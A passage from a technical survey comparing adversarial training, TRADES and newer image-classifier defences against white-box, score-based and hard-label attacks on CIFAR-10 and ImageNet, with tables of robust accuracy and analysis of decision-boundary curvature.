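2. The adversarial images replace the originals but keep the true labels.
3. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the cross-entropy on those images.

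The attack has to start from scratch for every batch because the network has changed since the last one. This typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced TRADES.

An image with a single brightness value shows how adversarial training moves the decision boundary. Suppose the budget is 0.03, a cat is at 0.30, and the network classifies anything above 0.32 as a dog. PGD finds 0.33, and training on that value with the label "cat" pushes the boundary up past it. If the nearest dog is at 0.40, an attacker can lower it only to 0.37, so a boundary between 0.33 and 0.37 protects both images. But if there is a dog at 0.35, an attacker can lower it to 0.32, so the two ranges overlap and no boundary protects both.

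### The TRADES loss

An image counts as an error under attack for one of two reasons. Either the network already gets the unaltered image wrong, or it gets the image right but the decision boundary lies within $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues write this as a sum:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives an example in which the two parts of robust error conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is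 only 50%.

Adversarial training puts both kinds of error into one number, the loss on the perturbed image. TRADES separates them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x), p(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. In the second, $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the class probabilities before and after the perturbation, and $D(p,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$ and use a cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. For a given $p(x)$, it differs from $D$ only by a constant.)

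Suppose a two-class network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the worst perturbation lowers it to 0.6. The adversarial training loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$. The TRADES loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.11$ for the unaltered image, plus $\beta$ times the divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.23. With $\beta = 6$ the total is 1.46, nearly all of it from the change in the prediction.

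The second term pushes the boundary away from the data. If the boundary runs through the cube of allowed perturbations, some images in the cube have a different top class from the original, and a confident prediction has to change a lot to reach a different class. Training lowers the term by making the predictions nearly constant throughout the cube, which keeps the boundary outside it. The term doesn't use the true label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

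TRADES also uses PGD to solve the inner problem, but starts from a copy of the image with a tiny amount of random noise added. At the original image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

### The price of a larger weight

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. At $\beta = 0.1$, clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy was 26.5%. Raising $\beta$ to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points, to 44.7%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added another 6 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by more than 5 points. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range, probably because the digits are easier to classify.

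The main TRADES model for CIFAR-10 used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and $\beta = 6$. It had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the TRADES model's robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

An entry based on TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of about 2,000 submissions. The models returned only labels, and the organisers ran the five best untargeted attacks from a parallel attack contest against each model. The average L2 perturbation needed to fool the winning entry was 11.4% larger than for the runner-up. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It ranked the defences against one another but didn't compare hard-label attacks with white-box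 attacks on the same model.

### The CIFAR-10 tests of 2020

Chen and Gu (RayS) and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (Sign Flip) both made that comparison in 2020, using CIFAR-10 and $\epsilon = 0.031$. Chen and Gu attacked WideResNet models on 1,000 random test images and allowed the hard-label attacks up to 40,000 queries per image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries.

Chen and Gu report robust accuracy, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues report success rates. Chen and Gu's results can be converted to success rates using their models' clean accuracies, which were 87.4% for adversarial training and 85.4% for TRADES. For example, the success rate of RayS against the adversarially trained model is $1 - 54.0/87.4 = 38.2\%$. In the table, the first four columns of figures come from Chen and Gu and the last two from Chen, Zhang and colleagues. SignHunter is a score-based attack that estimates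 the signs of the gradient.

| Attack | Adv. training, robust accuracy | Adv. training, success | TRADES, robust accuracy | TRADES, success | Adv. training, success (second test) | TRADES, success (second test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (hard-label) | – | – | – | – | 5.6% | – |
| Evolutionary attack (hard-label) | – | – | – | – | 12.1% | – |
| Sign-OPT (hard-label) | 85.1% | 2.6% | 84.0% | 1.6% | 6.3% | – |
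| HopSkipJump (hard-label) | 76.8% | 12.1% | 71.6% | 16.2% | 34.0% | 25.2% |
| Sign Flip (hard-label) | – | – | – | – | 41.6% | 29.8% |
| RayS (hard-label) | 54.0% | 38.2% | 57.3% | 32.9% | – | – |
| Square Attack (score-based) | 52.7% | 39.7% | 56.1% | 34.3% | – | – |
| SignHunter (score-based) | 50.9% | 41.8% | 56.1% | 34.3% | – | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, margin loss (white-box) | 51.5% | 41.1% | 55.3% | 35.2% | – | – |
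| PGD (white-box; 100 steps in the first test) | 50.6% | 42.1% | 56.3% | 34.1% | – | 34.0% |
| BPDA (white-box) | – | – | – | – | 50.9% | – |

In both tests, the best white-box attack beat the best hard-label attack. RayS fell short by 3.9 points on adversarial training and 2.3 on TRADES, and Sign Flip by 9.3 and 4.2. RayS broke 91% as many images as the best white-box attack on adversarial training and 93% as many on TRADES, while Sign Flip broke 82% and 88% as many. The score-based attacks mostly fell between RayS and PGD. This order is expected when a model's gradients are useful, so both defences pass the check for gradient masking.

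The defences also work well in absolute terms. RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a quarter of the queries, although that network was much smaller. Against the defended models, it found an average distance to the boundary of 0.038 for adversarial training and 0.040 for TRADES. Both are slightly above the 0.031 budget, but RayS still found a boundary within the budget for a large minority of images.

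### Whether the two groups attacked the same models

The two tests on TRADES are probably comparable, because PGD succeeded on 34.1% of images in one and 34.0% in the other. RayS had a success rate 3.1 percentage points higher than Sign Flip's, with less than half the query budget. But if each test used about 1,000 images, the sampling error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the lead is too small to rank the two attacks.

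The adversarially trained models are harder to match across papers. Chen and Gu's code repository lists both the retrained model from their paper and the weaker original released by Mądry and colleagues. RayS reduced the original's accuracy from 87.1% (clean) to 50.7% (robust), a success rate of 41.8%. Sign Flip's success rate of 41.6% is almost the same, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues may have attacked the original. If so, the two hard-label attacks performed about equally well on it, and Sign Flip's apparent 3.4-point lead comes from attacking a weaker model.

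The white-box results fit this explanation less well. In Chen and Gu's list, the original model has a robust accuracy of 47.0% under white-box attack, which corresponds to a success rate of 46%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 50.9%. They label their attack BPDA, a method from Athalye and colleagues that computes gradients by replacing any component that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. Adversarial training has no such component, so the attack was presumably close to ordinary PGD, perhaps with more steps or restarts. Either a stronger white-box attack or a different model would explain the extra 5 points. Sign Flip's 9.3-point shortfall on adversarial training is therefore less certain than its 4.2-point shortfall on TRADES.

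### How weak attacks flatter a defence

In Chen and Gu's test, HopSkipJump left the adversarially trained model with 76.8% robust accuracy, nearly 23 points more than RayS did. Sign-OPT left it with 85.1%, only 2.3 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who tested the model only with Sign-OPT would have concluded that hard-label attacks posed little threat.

Testing with a weak attack can also rank defences in the wrong order. Adversarial training appeared more robust than TRADES under HopSkipJump, with 76.8% against 71.6%, but TRADES was ahead by 3 to 6 points under RayS and all the score-based and white-box attacks in the same test.

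HopSkipJump had a success rate of 34.0% against adversarial training in the test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, compared with 12.1% in Chen and Gu's test. The larger query budget in the first test can't explain the difference. Successful attacks there took a median of 4,450 queries, so HopSkipJump had already broken about 17% of the images by that point, more than it broke with 40,000 queries in Chen and Gu's test. The original model is somewhat easier to attack than the retrained one, but that difference raised RayS's success rate by less than 4 points. The implementation or its settings probably account for much of the gap, as with the ImageNet results for undefended networks.

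A weak white-box attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that their main TRADES model had 81.2% robust accuracy under the attack they list as Carlini-Wagner, but 56.6% under PGD. The original Carlini-Wagner attack keeps the perturbation's L2 norm small, which may explain its poor performance under an L-infinity limit. When Chen and Gu used the Carlini-Wagner margin loss in PGD, the resulting attack was the strongest against TRADES in their test.

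Zhang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them to the target. Their target was a TRADES model with $\beta = 1$, which is less robust than the main one. Examples from an ordinarily trained substitute fooled it on about 1% of the images it had classified correctly, and examples from an adversarially trained substitute fooled it on 21%. RayS succeeded on 33% of images against the more robust TRADES model, so on these defences an attacker gains more from the target's own labels than from a substitute's gradients.

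### What more queries buy

Adversarial training makes hard-label attacks succeed less often, and the successful ones need more queries. Sign Flip's successful attacks took a median of 282 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 5,486 on the adversarially trained one. The two medians come from different query budgets and networks, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The increase is consistent with a finding by Zheng and colleagues, who ran hard-label and score-based attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. The ImageNet pictures that took the most queries were far from the decision boundary, and adversarial training moves more pictures away from the boundary.

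Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks' query counts on the same images, which avoids the bias of averaging over different sets of successes. Against the TRADES model, on the images where HopSkipJump succeeded, it needed a median of 3,569 queries and Sign Flip needed 1,844. Against the adversarially trained model, the medians were 4,450 and 2,972.

Chen and Gu plotted these models' robust accuracy and average boundary distance under RayS, and both levelled off after about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration attempts one flip, and a successful flip also needs a binary search, so 10,000 iterations take somewhat more than 10,000 queries.

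The levelling off fits the way RayS works. Its first pass takes about 7,200 attempts, and about 3,000 more let it try every coordinate a second time. By then many searches will have reached a local optimum and will only repeat flips that already failed. A larger query budget is therefore unlikely to close the gap of a few points between RayS and PGD.

### Later models and a direct comparison

Chen and Gu's repository extends the RayS test to 16 CIFAR-10 models, the newest from late 2020. For 12 of them, robust accuracy under RayS was 0.2 to 5.8 points higher than the developers' own white-box figure. Chen and Gu therefore warn that RayS can overstate the accuracy of truly robust models, and refer readers to AutoAttack for the best estimate. Because AutoAttack combines four attacks, its figures for adversarial training and TRADES should be lower than those of the single attacks in the table.

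The six models with the largest boundary distances in the list all used extra training data. One of them, RST, had 89.7% clean accuracy and 64.6% robust accuracy under RayS, compared with 85.4% and 57.3% for TRADES. Extra data thus improved both figures, whereas changing $\beta$ only raises one by lowering the other.

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later tested both RayS and Sign Flip on a CIFAR-10 ResNet trained with TRADES, which had 80.9% clean accuracy. The test used 1,000 images and 10,000 queries per image. Its L-infinity budget was 0.1, more than three times the usual 0.031, so the success rates don't measure robustness at the usual budget.

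| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | hard-label | 69.3% | 14.3% | 832 |
| HopSkipJump | hard-label | 36.5% | 54.9% | 2,149 |
| Sign Flip | hard-label | 24.4% | 69.8% | 2,240 |
| RayS | hard-label | 7.3% | 91.0% | 721 |
| Square Attack | score-based | 5.7% | 93.0% | 854 |
| SignHunter | score-based | 4.4% | 94.6% | 439 |

The hard-label attacks ranked in the same order as in 2020, and RayS was again within a few points of the score-based attacks. Its lead over Sign Flip was much larger than the 2020 results would suggest. The smaller query budget may partly explain this, since Sign Flip's successful attacks averaged 15,512 queries in the 2020 test on adversarial training, and a limit of 10,000 would have cut off many of them. RayS is therefore the better choice when queries are limited, but the 2020 results show no clear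 advantage for either attack when queries are plentiful.

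## Whether adversarial training protects less against hard-label attackers

Within a fixed perturbation budget, RayS fooled adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on more than 90% as many images as the best white-box attack did. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) instead compared the sizes of the perturbations that attacks find. It concluded that adversarial training helps much less against hard-label attacks than against white-box ones, because it flattens the decision boundary and a flat boundary is easier to locate from labels.

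### The flat-boundary argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The most successful hard-label attacks under L2, such as HopSkipJump, estimate the boundary's normal by probing around a boundary point.
2. The estimate is more useful on a flat boundary. A perfectly flat boundary has the same normal everywhere, so an estimate made at any point also gives the direction from the original picture to the nearest boundary point.
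3. Adversarial training makes the boundary flatter.
4. Adversarial training therefore hinders a hard-label attacker by moving the boundary away, but also helps by making the normal easier to estimate. It should gain less against this attacker than against one who can compute the normal from the model's gradients.

The argument doesn't cover every hard-label attack. RayS and Sign Flip search over sign vectors and never estimate a normal.

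*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines the curvature of a decision boundary using the largest ball that fits inside a region and touches the boundary at a given point. If $R$ is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is $\kappa = 1/R$. A flat boundary has zero curvature because a ball of any size fits against it.

### How GeoDA uses a flat boundary

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, had already built a hard-label attack on the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat. GeoDA estimates the normal from random probes, much as HopSkipJump does, but then returns to the original picture $x$ and searches outwards along the estimated normal $\hat{w}_t$:

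$$x_t = x + \hat{r}_t \hat{w}_t$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the distance at which the label changes. The next round starts from the new boundary point $x_t$ and gets about 40% more queries than the previous one. For L-infinity attacks, GeoDA searches along the signs of $\hat{w}_t$ instead.

Suppose the original picture is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line through (3, 0), and the attack has reached (3, 4), at a distance of 5 from the original. The boundary's normal there is (1, 0). GeoDA searches from the original in that direction and finds the nearest boundary point, (3, 0), in one round. HopSkipJump steps outwards from the current boundary point and then moves back towards the original, so its first round would reach a distance of 3.35.

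GeoDA can fail when the boundary is curved. Let the wrong-label region be a disc of radius 2.5 centred at (5.5, 0), so the nearest boundary point is again (3, 0). At the boundary point (4, 2), the normal into the disc is (0.6, −0.8). A search from the original in that direction gets no closer than 4.4 to the disc's centre, so it never enters the disc. *CGBA* (2023) describes the same problem on highly curved boundaries and introduces a later hard-label attack that searches along a semicircle instead of a straight line.

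Rahmati and colleagues proved in 2020 that GeoDA converges to the shortest L2 perturbation, of length $r$, if the number of queries is unlimited and $\kappa r < 1$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the decision boundary. In the disc example $\kappa r$ is 1.2, so the proof does not apply. A defence that moves the boundary farther away but also flattens it can leave $\kappa r$ about the same, and GeoDA's task is then about as hard as before, relative to the distance.

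### The robustness gain

Rahmati and colleagues defined the robustness gain in 2021 as

$$\eta = \frac{\ell_2^{\text{robust}}}{\ell_2^{\text{regular}}}$$

where the numerator is the L2 length of the perturbation an attack needs on the adversarially trained network and the denominator is the length it needs on the ordinarily trained one. A gain of 1 means that adversarial training made no difference to that attack.

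Rahmati and colleagues compared a regular ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. Over 1,000 correctly classified pictures, the white-box attack DeepFool needed an L2 distance of 0.209 on the regular network and 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training increased the distance by a factor of about 17. They then ran three hard-label attacks, HopSkipJump, GeoDA and the Boundary Attack, on 300 pictures that both networks classified correctly. The factor was smaller for all three than for DeepFool, and it rose with the number of queries. They inferred that adversarial training improves robustness less when the attacker knows less about the network.

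At any given query budget, the attacker still needed larger perturbations to fool the robust network than the regular one. The "double edge" therefore only reduces the benefit of adversarial training, and the experiment gives defenders no reason to avoid it.

DeepFool's behaviour supports the claim that the robust network is closer to linear. DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step, and it took fewer steps on the robust network (median 2, maximum 4) than on the regular one (median 4, maximum 15), even though the robust network's boundary was much farther away. But DeepFool computes exact gradients, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker can estimate the boundary's normal from labels.

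GeoDA provides more direct evidence. On the regular network, GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of almost the same size, but on the robust network, GeoDA's were much smaller for the same number of queries. This fits the argument, since GeoDA relies more heavily on a flat boundary. However, some of GeoDA's lead could come from a version that restricts its probes to smooth, low-frequency patterns. In the 2020 test, that restriction cut GeoDA's median distance after 1,000 queries from 11.76 to 8.16, and Rahmati and colleagues don't specify which version they used in 2021.

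### Why few queries lower the gain

If a hard-label attacker stops early, both networks' distances are still close to the starting distance, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the shape of the boundary. Suppose the shortest perturbations have lengths $r_R$ on the robust network and $r_S$ on the regular one, and the unfinished searches leave excess distances $e_R$ and $e_S$. Then

$$\eta = \frac{r_R + e_R}{r_S + e_S}$$

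Even if flatness gave the attacker no advantage and both searches had the same excess, the gain would be below 17. With DeepFool's distances as the shortest, an excess of 10 gives a gain of $13.618/10.209 = 1.33$, an excess of 1 gives 3.8, and an excess of 0.1 gives 12.

The 2020 GeoDA test, which used 350 ImageNet images and a regular ResNet-50, shows how large the excess can be. The table gives the median L2 distances measured in that test and the gains calculated by assuming that the robust network has the same excess.

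| Attack | Distance, 1,000 queries | Distance, 5,000 queries | Distance, 20,000 queries | Calculated gain, 1,000 queries | Calculated gain, 5,000 queries | Calculated gain, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.66 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 1.23 | 1.85 | 2.84 |
| GeoDA, unrestricted probes | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 2.02 | 4.22 |

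The calculated gains are low and rise with the number of queries, the pattern Rahmati and colleagues attribute to flatness. Even after 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's distance on the regular network was about nine times DeepFool's.

A gain of 17 would hardly be possible for HopSkipJump with 1,000 queries, because it would require a distance of about 250 on the robust network. An attacker can start from a picture of uniform random noise, which typically lies at a distance of at most 224 from any ImageNet picture of this size when pixel values are between 0 and 1.

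(The two papers disagree about DeepFool itself. The 2020 test lists a median distance of 0.026 on a regular ResNet-50, an eighth of the 2021 figure. Different pictures are unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the scale or settings probably changed. Using 0.026 would raise the largest calculated gain only from 4.2 to 4.4.)

The assumption of an equal excess may be too favourable to the robust network. Suppose both boundaries are flat and the attacker's estimated normal is wrong by 60 degrees. A search in that direction meets each boundary at twice the shortest distance, because $1/\cos 60° = 2$. The distances become 0.418 and 7.236, and the gain is still 17. The same error in direction therefore adds more distance when the boundary is farther away.

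GeoDA's error bound contains both effects. After $T$ rounds with $N_i$ queries in round $i$, its excess distance is at most

$$\lambda^T (r_0 - r) + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda^{T-i} r_i}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting distance, $r_i$ is the distance in round $i$, and $\lambda$ is a convergence rate below 1. The term with $r_0$ is the remaining part of the starting distance, and it brings the gain closer to 1. The sum is the penalty for estimating normals from a limited number of queries. It grows with the distance to the boundary, so it puts the robust network's attacker at a disadvantage.

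A measured gain below 17 can therefore come from an unfinished search, from better estimates on a flatter boundary, or from both. The Boundary Attack's gains suggest that unfinished searches matter a good deal, since that attack takes a random walk and doesn't estimate the boundary's normal. They don't rule out flatness, because a flatter boundary would also let the walk take longer sideways steps. GeoDA's improvement relative to HopSkipJump is better evidence for flatness than the low gains are, because both attacks were tested on the same networks with the same query budgets.

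### How much flatter the boundary becomes

Later measurements by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, support the claim that adversarial training flattens the boundary. They measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the boundary was flatter in adversarially trained networks, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was smaller along random directions than along the directions in which the boundary lies closest. HopSkipJump and GeoDA probe in random directions, so flattening may do little to improve the accuracy of each local estimate. It could still help these attacks by making that estimate a better guide to the nearest boundary point.

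Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature from labels alone by fitting a circle through successive boundary points of a hard-label attack. In targeted attacks on ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, at L2 distances of 30 to 40, the typical curvature was 11 to 22 times lower for three robust networks than for the standard one. This reduction is about as large as the 17-fold increase in distance measured with DeepFool, so the product $\kappa r$, on which GeoDA's convergence depends, might hardly change. The comparison is rough because it combines different networks and because Sun measured curvature far from the nearest boundary.

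Measurements from targeted attacks also overstate how much boundary curvature there is to flatten. On the standard ImageNet network, Sun found curvature about 60 times lower in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones at the same distance. GeoDA is untargeted, so it already faces a fairly flat boundary on a standard network.

Sun's attack didn't converge faster on robust networks, despite their flatter decision boundaries. Sun ran it for 60 iterations on the robust ImageNet networks and 40 on the standard one because of "the difference in converging speed". Sun also warns against treating estimated curvature as a simple indicator of an attack's speed or success rate.

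### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair test would remove the difference in starting distance. For each picture and each network, the tester could:

1. use strong white-box attacks to find the shortest known perturbation, of length $r$;
2. start the hard-label attack from a boundary point at a distance of $10r$;
3. count the queries it needs to reach $2r$, and measure the angle between each estimated normal and the true one.

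With DeepFool's figures, the attack would have to go from about 2.1 to 0.42 on the regular network and from about 36 to 7.2 on the robust one. It should need fewer queries on the robust network if flatness helps, but a similar number on both if the low gains come only from unfinished searches. The angles would show whether any advantage comes from more accurate normals or from normals that vary less along the boundary.

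The test should also include robust networks made without adversarial training. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that penalising curvature during ordinary training gives comparable robustness. Comparing networks with similar boundary distances but different curvatures could show whether query counts depend on curvature or on some other effect of adversarial training.

### RobustBlack: success within a small budget

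*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how adversarial training affects the success rates of 13 untargeted black-box attacks on ImageNet models from RobustBench. The attacks used 5,000 validation images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

Only Sign Flip, of the 13 attacks, is a hard-label attack. Square Attack uses the model's scores, nine are transfer attacks, and BASES and TREMBA combine substitute models with queries to the target.

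Transfer attacks rarely succeeded against the adversarially trained model. LGV, which builds its perturbations on a collection of variants of one substitute, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images, but no transfer attack from an ordinarily trained substitute reached 3% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues report that Square's success rate fell from 79.0% to 16.1%, although their text also links the 79% figure to a test with a budget of 16/255.

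The table gives success rates on seven robust models. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The ConvNeXt models and Swin transformers also had large-scale pretraining and extensive data augmentation.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square (score-based) | Sign Flip (hard-label) | LGV (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
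| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Sign Flip's success rates are low partly because Djilani and colleagues allowed it only 1,000 queries. Its successful attacks typically needed more than that in 2020, on an undefended ResNet-50 and with about twice the perturbation budget. Sign Flip was also one of only two attacks in RobustBlack with a success rate of 40% or less on the undefended network. The finding that extra queries change little comes from BASES and TREMBA, so it isn't evidence about how a hard-label attacker would do with more queries. RobustBlack also doesn't include the hard-label attacks RayS and HopSkipJump.

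These results appear to contradict Rahmati and colleagues. Adversarial training lowered AutoAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 100% to 43.8%. It lowered the success rate of Square, a more limited attack, from 79.0% to 16.1%, which is a larger proportional drop.

Adversarial training can have a lower robustness gain against a hard-label attack than against a white-box attack, yet stop only the hard-label attack within a given perturbation budget. Suppose that, for one image, a white-box attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.2 on a regular network and 3.6 on a robust one, while a hard-label attack with few queries finds them at 4 and 8. The robustness gain, which is the ratio of the two distances, is 18 for the white-box attack and 2 for the hard-label attack. But if the budget is 5, the white-box attack succeeds on both networks and the hard-label attack succeeds only on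 the regular one. For a defender who cares whether an attack succeeds within a given budget, a low robustness gain therefore does not necessarily mean weak protection.

### White-box robustness as a guide

Djilani and colleagues also claim that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. Across nine robust models, those that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted the black-box attacks better too. The Sign Flip results support this for large differences, with success rates of 3.8% to 4.6% on the three ResNets and 1.3% to 1.7% on the four stronger models. Within the stronger group, the order differs from AutoAttack's, but the differences in Sign Flip's success rates are too small to interpret, since a rate near 1.5% on 5,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

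Djilani and colleagues attribute the poor results of Sign Flip and Square on the stronger models partly to decision boundaries that differ from a substitute model's, but neither attack uses a substitute. A simpler explanation is that the stronger models' boundaries are farther from the inputs, which would also explain AutoAttack's lower success rates.

The proxy is less reliable for attacks that use substitute models. One defence combines a robust network with an ordinarily trained one. AutoAttack succeeded against it on only 25.5% of pictures, the lowest rate of the nine, but BASES succeeded on 4.8%, compared with 1.3% against Swin-L. The ordinary network probably resembles the attacker's substitutes.

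An attacker limited to about 1,000 queries may do better with a robust substitute than with the target's labels. When Djilani and colleagues gave BASES robust substitutes, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, compared with 1.7% for Sign Flip. On ResNet-18, several pure transfer attacks with a robust substitute exceeded 12%, compared with 4.6% for Sign Flip.

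## Feature scattering and k-winners-take-all: when a hard-label attack beats a gradient attack

On adversarial training and TRADES, the best white-box attack broke more images than any hard-label attack. In 2020, the hard-label attacks RayS and Sign Flip reversed that order on four newer CIFAR-10 defences. Three of these, feature scattering, sensible adversarial training and adversarial interpolation, change the images a network trains on, while k-winners-take-all changes the network so that its gradients mislead an attacker. Under PGD, all four had looked more robust than plain adversarial training.

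### What the reversal proves

A white-box attacker has a copy of the model and can run any hard-label attack on it, with the number of queries limited only by compute. So if a hard-label attack finds an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ on an image that PGD failed to break, the model was vulnerable on that image and PGD missed it. Anyone can confirm the result by checking that the perturbation is within $\epsilon$ and that the model's label is wrong.

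On 1,000 test images, a feature-scattering network classified 704 correctly under PGD and 445 under RayS. RayS therefore broke at least 259 images that PGD failed to break. PGD may also have broken some images that RayS missed, in which case running both attacks would push the robust accuracy below 44.5%.

The inference holds only if both attacks are run on the same model and images with the same budget. It also doesn't show why PGD did worse, which may be because it followed useless gradients, maximised a poor loss, stopped too early or contained a bug. A defence can help even when a hard-label attack beats PGD. RayS breaks nearly every image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so 44.5% is still an improvement. If the hard-label attack does worse than PGD, that doesn't show the PGD result is reliable, because hard-label attacks can also fail.

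### How feature scattering trains a network

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, tried to fix label leaking. Ordinary adversarial training uses the true label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation can contain information about the label. The network may then learn to predict the label from the perturbation instead of the picture.

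Feature scattering computes its perturbations without labels. It takes a batch of $n$ images and moves their features, the network's outputs just before the softmax, away from the features of the original batch. The cost of matching original image $i$ with perturbed image $j$ is the cosine distance between their features:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f(x_i) \cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2 \, \|f(x'_j)\|_2}$$

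The distance between the two batches is the cost of the cheapest complete matching, known as the optimal-transport distance:

$$D = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

$T_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair $i, j$ in the matching. If all images have equal weight, each row and column of $T$ sums to $1/n$.

Suppose a batch contains a cat with features (1, 0) and a dog with features (0, 1). If the perturbations swap these features, the network represents each image as it originally represented the other. But the batch as a whole has the same features as before, so the optimal matching pairs the cat with the perturbed dog and the dog with the perturbed cat, and $D$ is zero. If the perturbations instead move the features outwards, to (0.8, −0.6) for the cat and (−0.6, 0.8) for the dog, $D$ is 0.2.

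Each training update then has three steps:

1. The method moves every image in the batch to a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. It takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the signs of the gradient of $D$, and clips the result to the budget.
3. It changes the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, using the true labels in a softened form.

Zhang and Wang wanted training perturbations that spread out in many directions instead of all moving toward the decision boundary. An attacker does move toward the boundary, so the training perturbations can miss the changes an attacker would look for, as in the cat and dog example. The method also takes only one step per image, while the adversarially trained network in the same paper was trained with seven.

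### Warning signs in the original tests

Zhang and Wang measured a robust accuracy of 68.6% for feature scattering on CIFAR-10 against 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 44.8% for plain adversarial training. The matching between clean and perturbed images seemed to matter a great deal, since robust accuracy fell to 56.0% when they paired each image only with its own perturbed version.

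Other figures in the same paper suggest that PGD was missing some adversarial examples. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss barely changed robust accuracy on the adversarially trained network (45.4%), but lowered it by 8 points, to 60.6%, on the feature-scattering network. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, where robust accuracy fell from 46.2% to 30.6%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, so the shorter attack had stopped far too soon.

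Zhang and Wang used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking. Adversarial examples from an undefended network left the accuracy at about 89%, and examples from a second feature-scattering network left it at about 80% or more. The white-box attacks lowered it further, so the defence passed the check. But the second network had the same defence as the target, so an attack that overestimates the robustness of one will probably overestimate that of the other. The undefended network was easy to attack but unlike the target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. A failed transfer attack therefore can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, and it is weak support for a higher one.

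### RayS on three training methods

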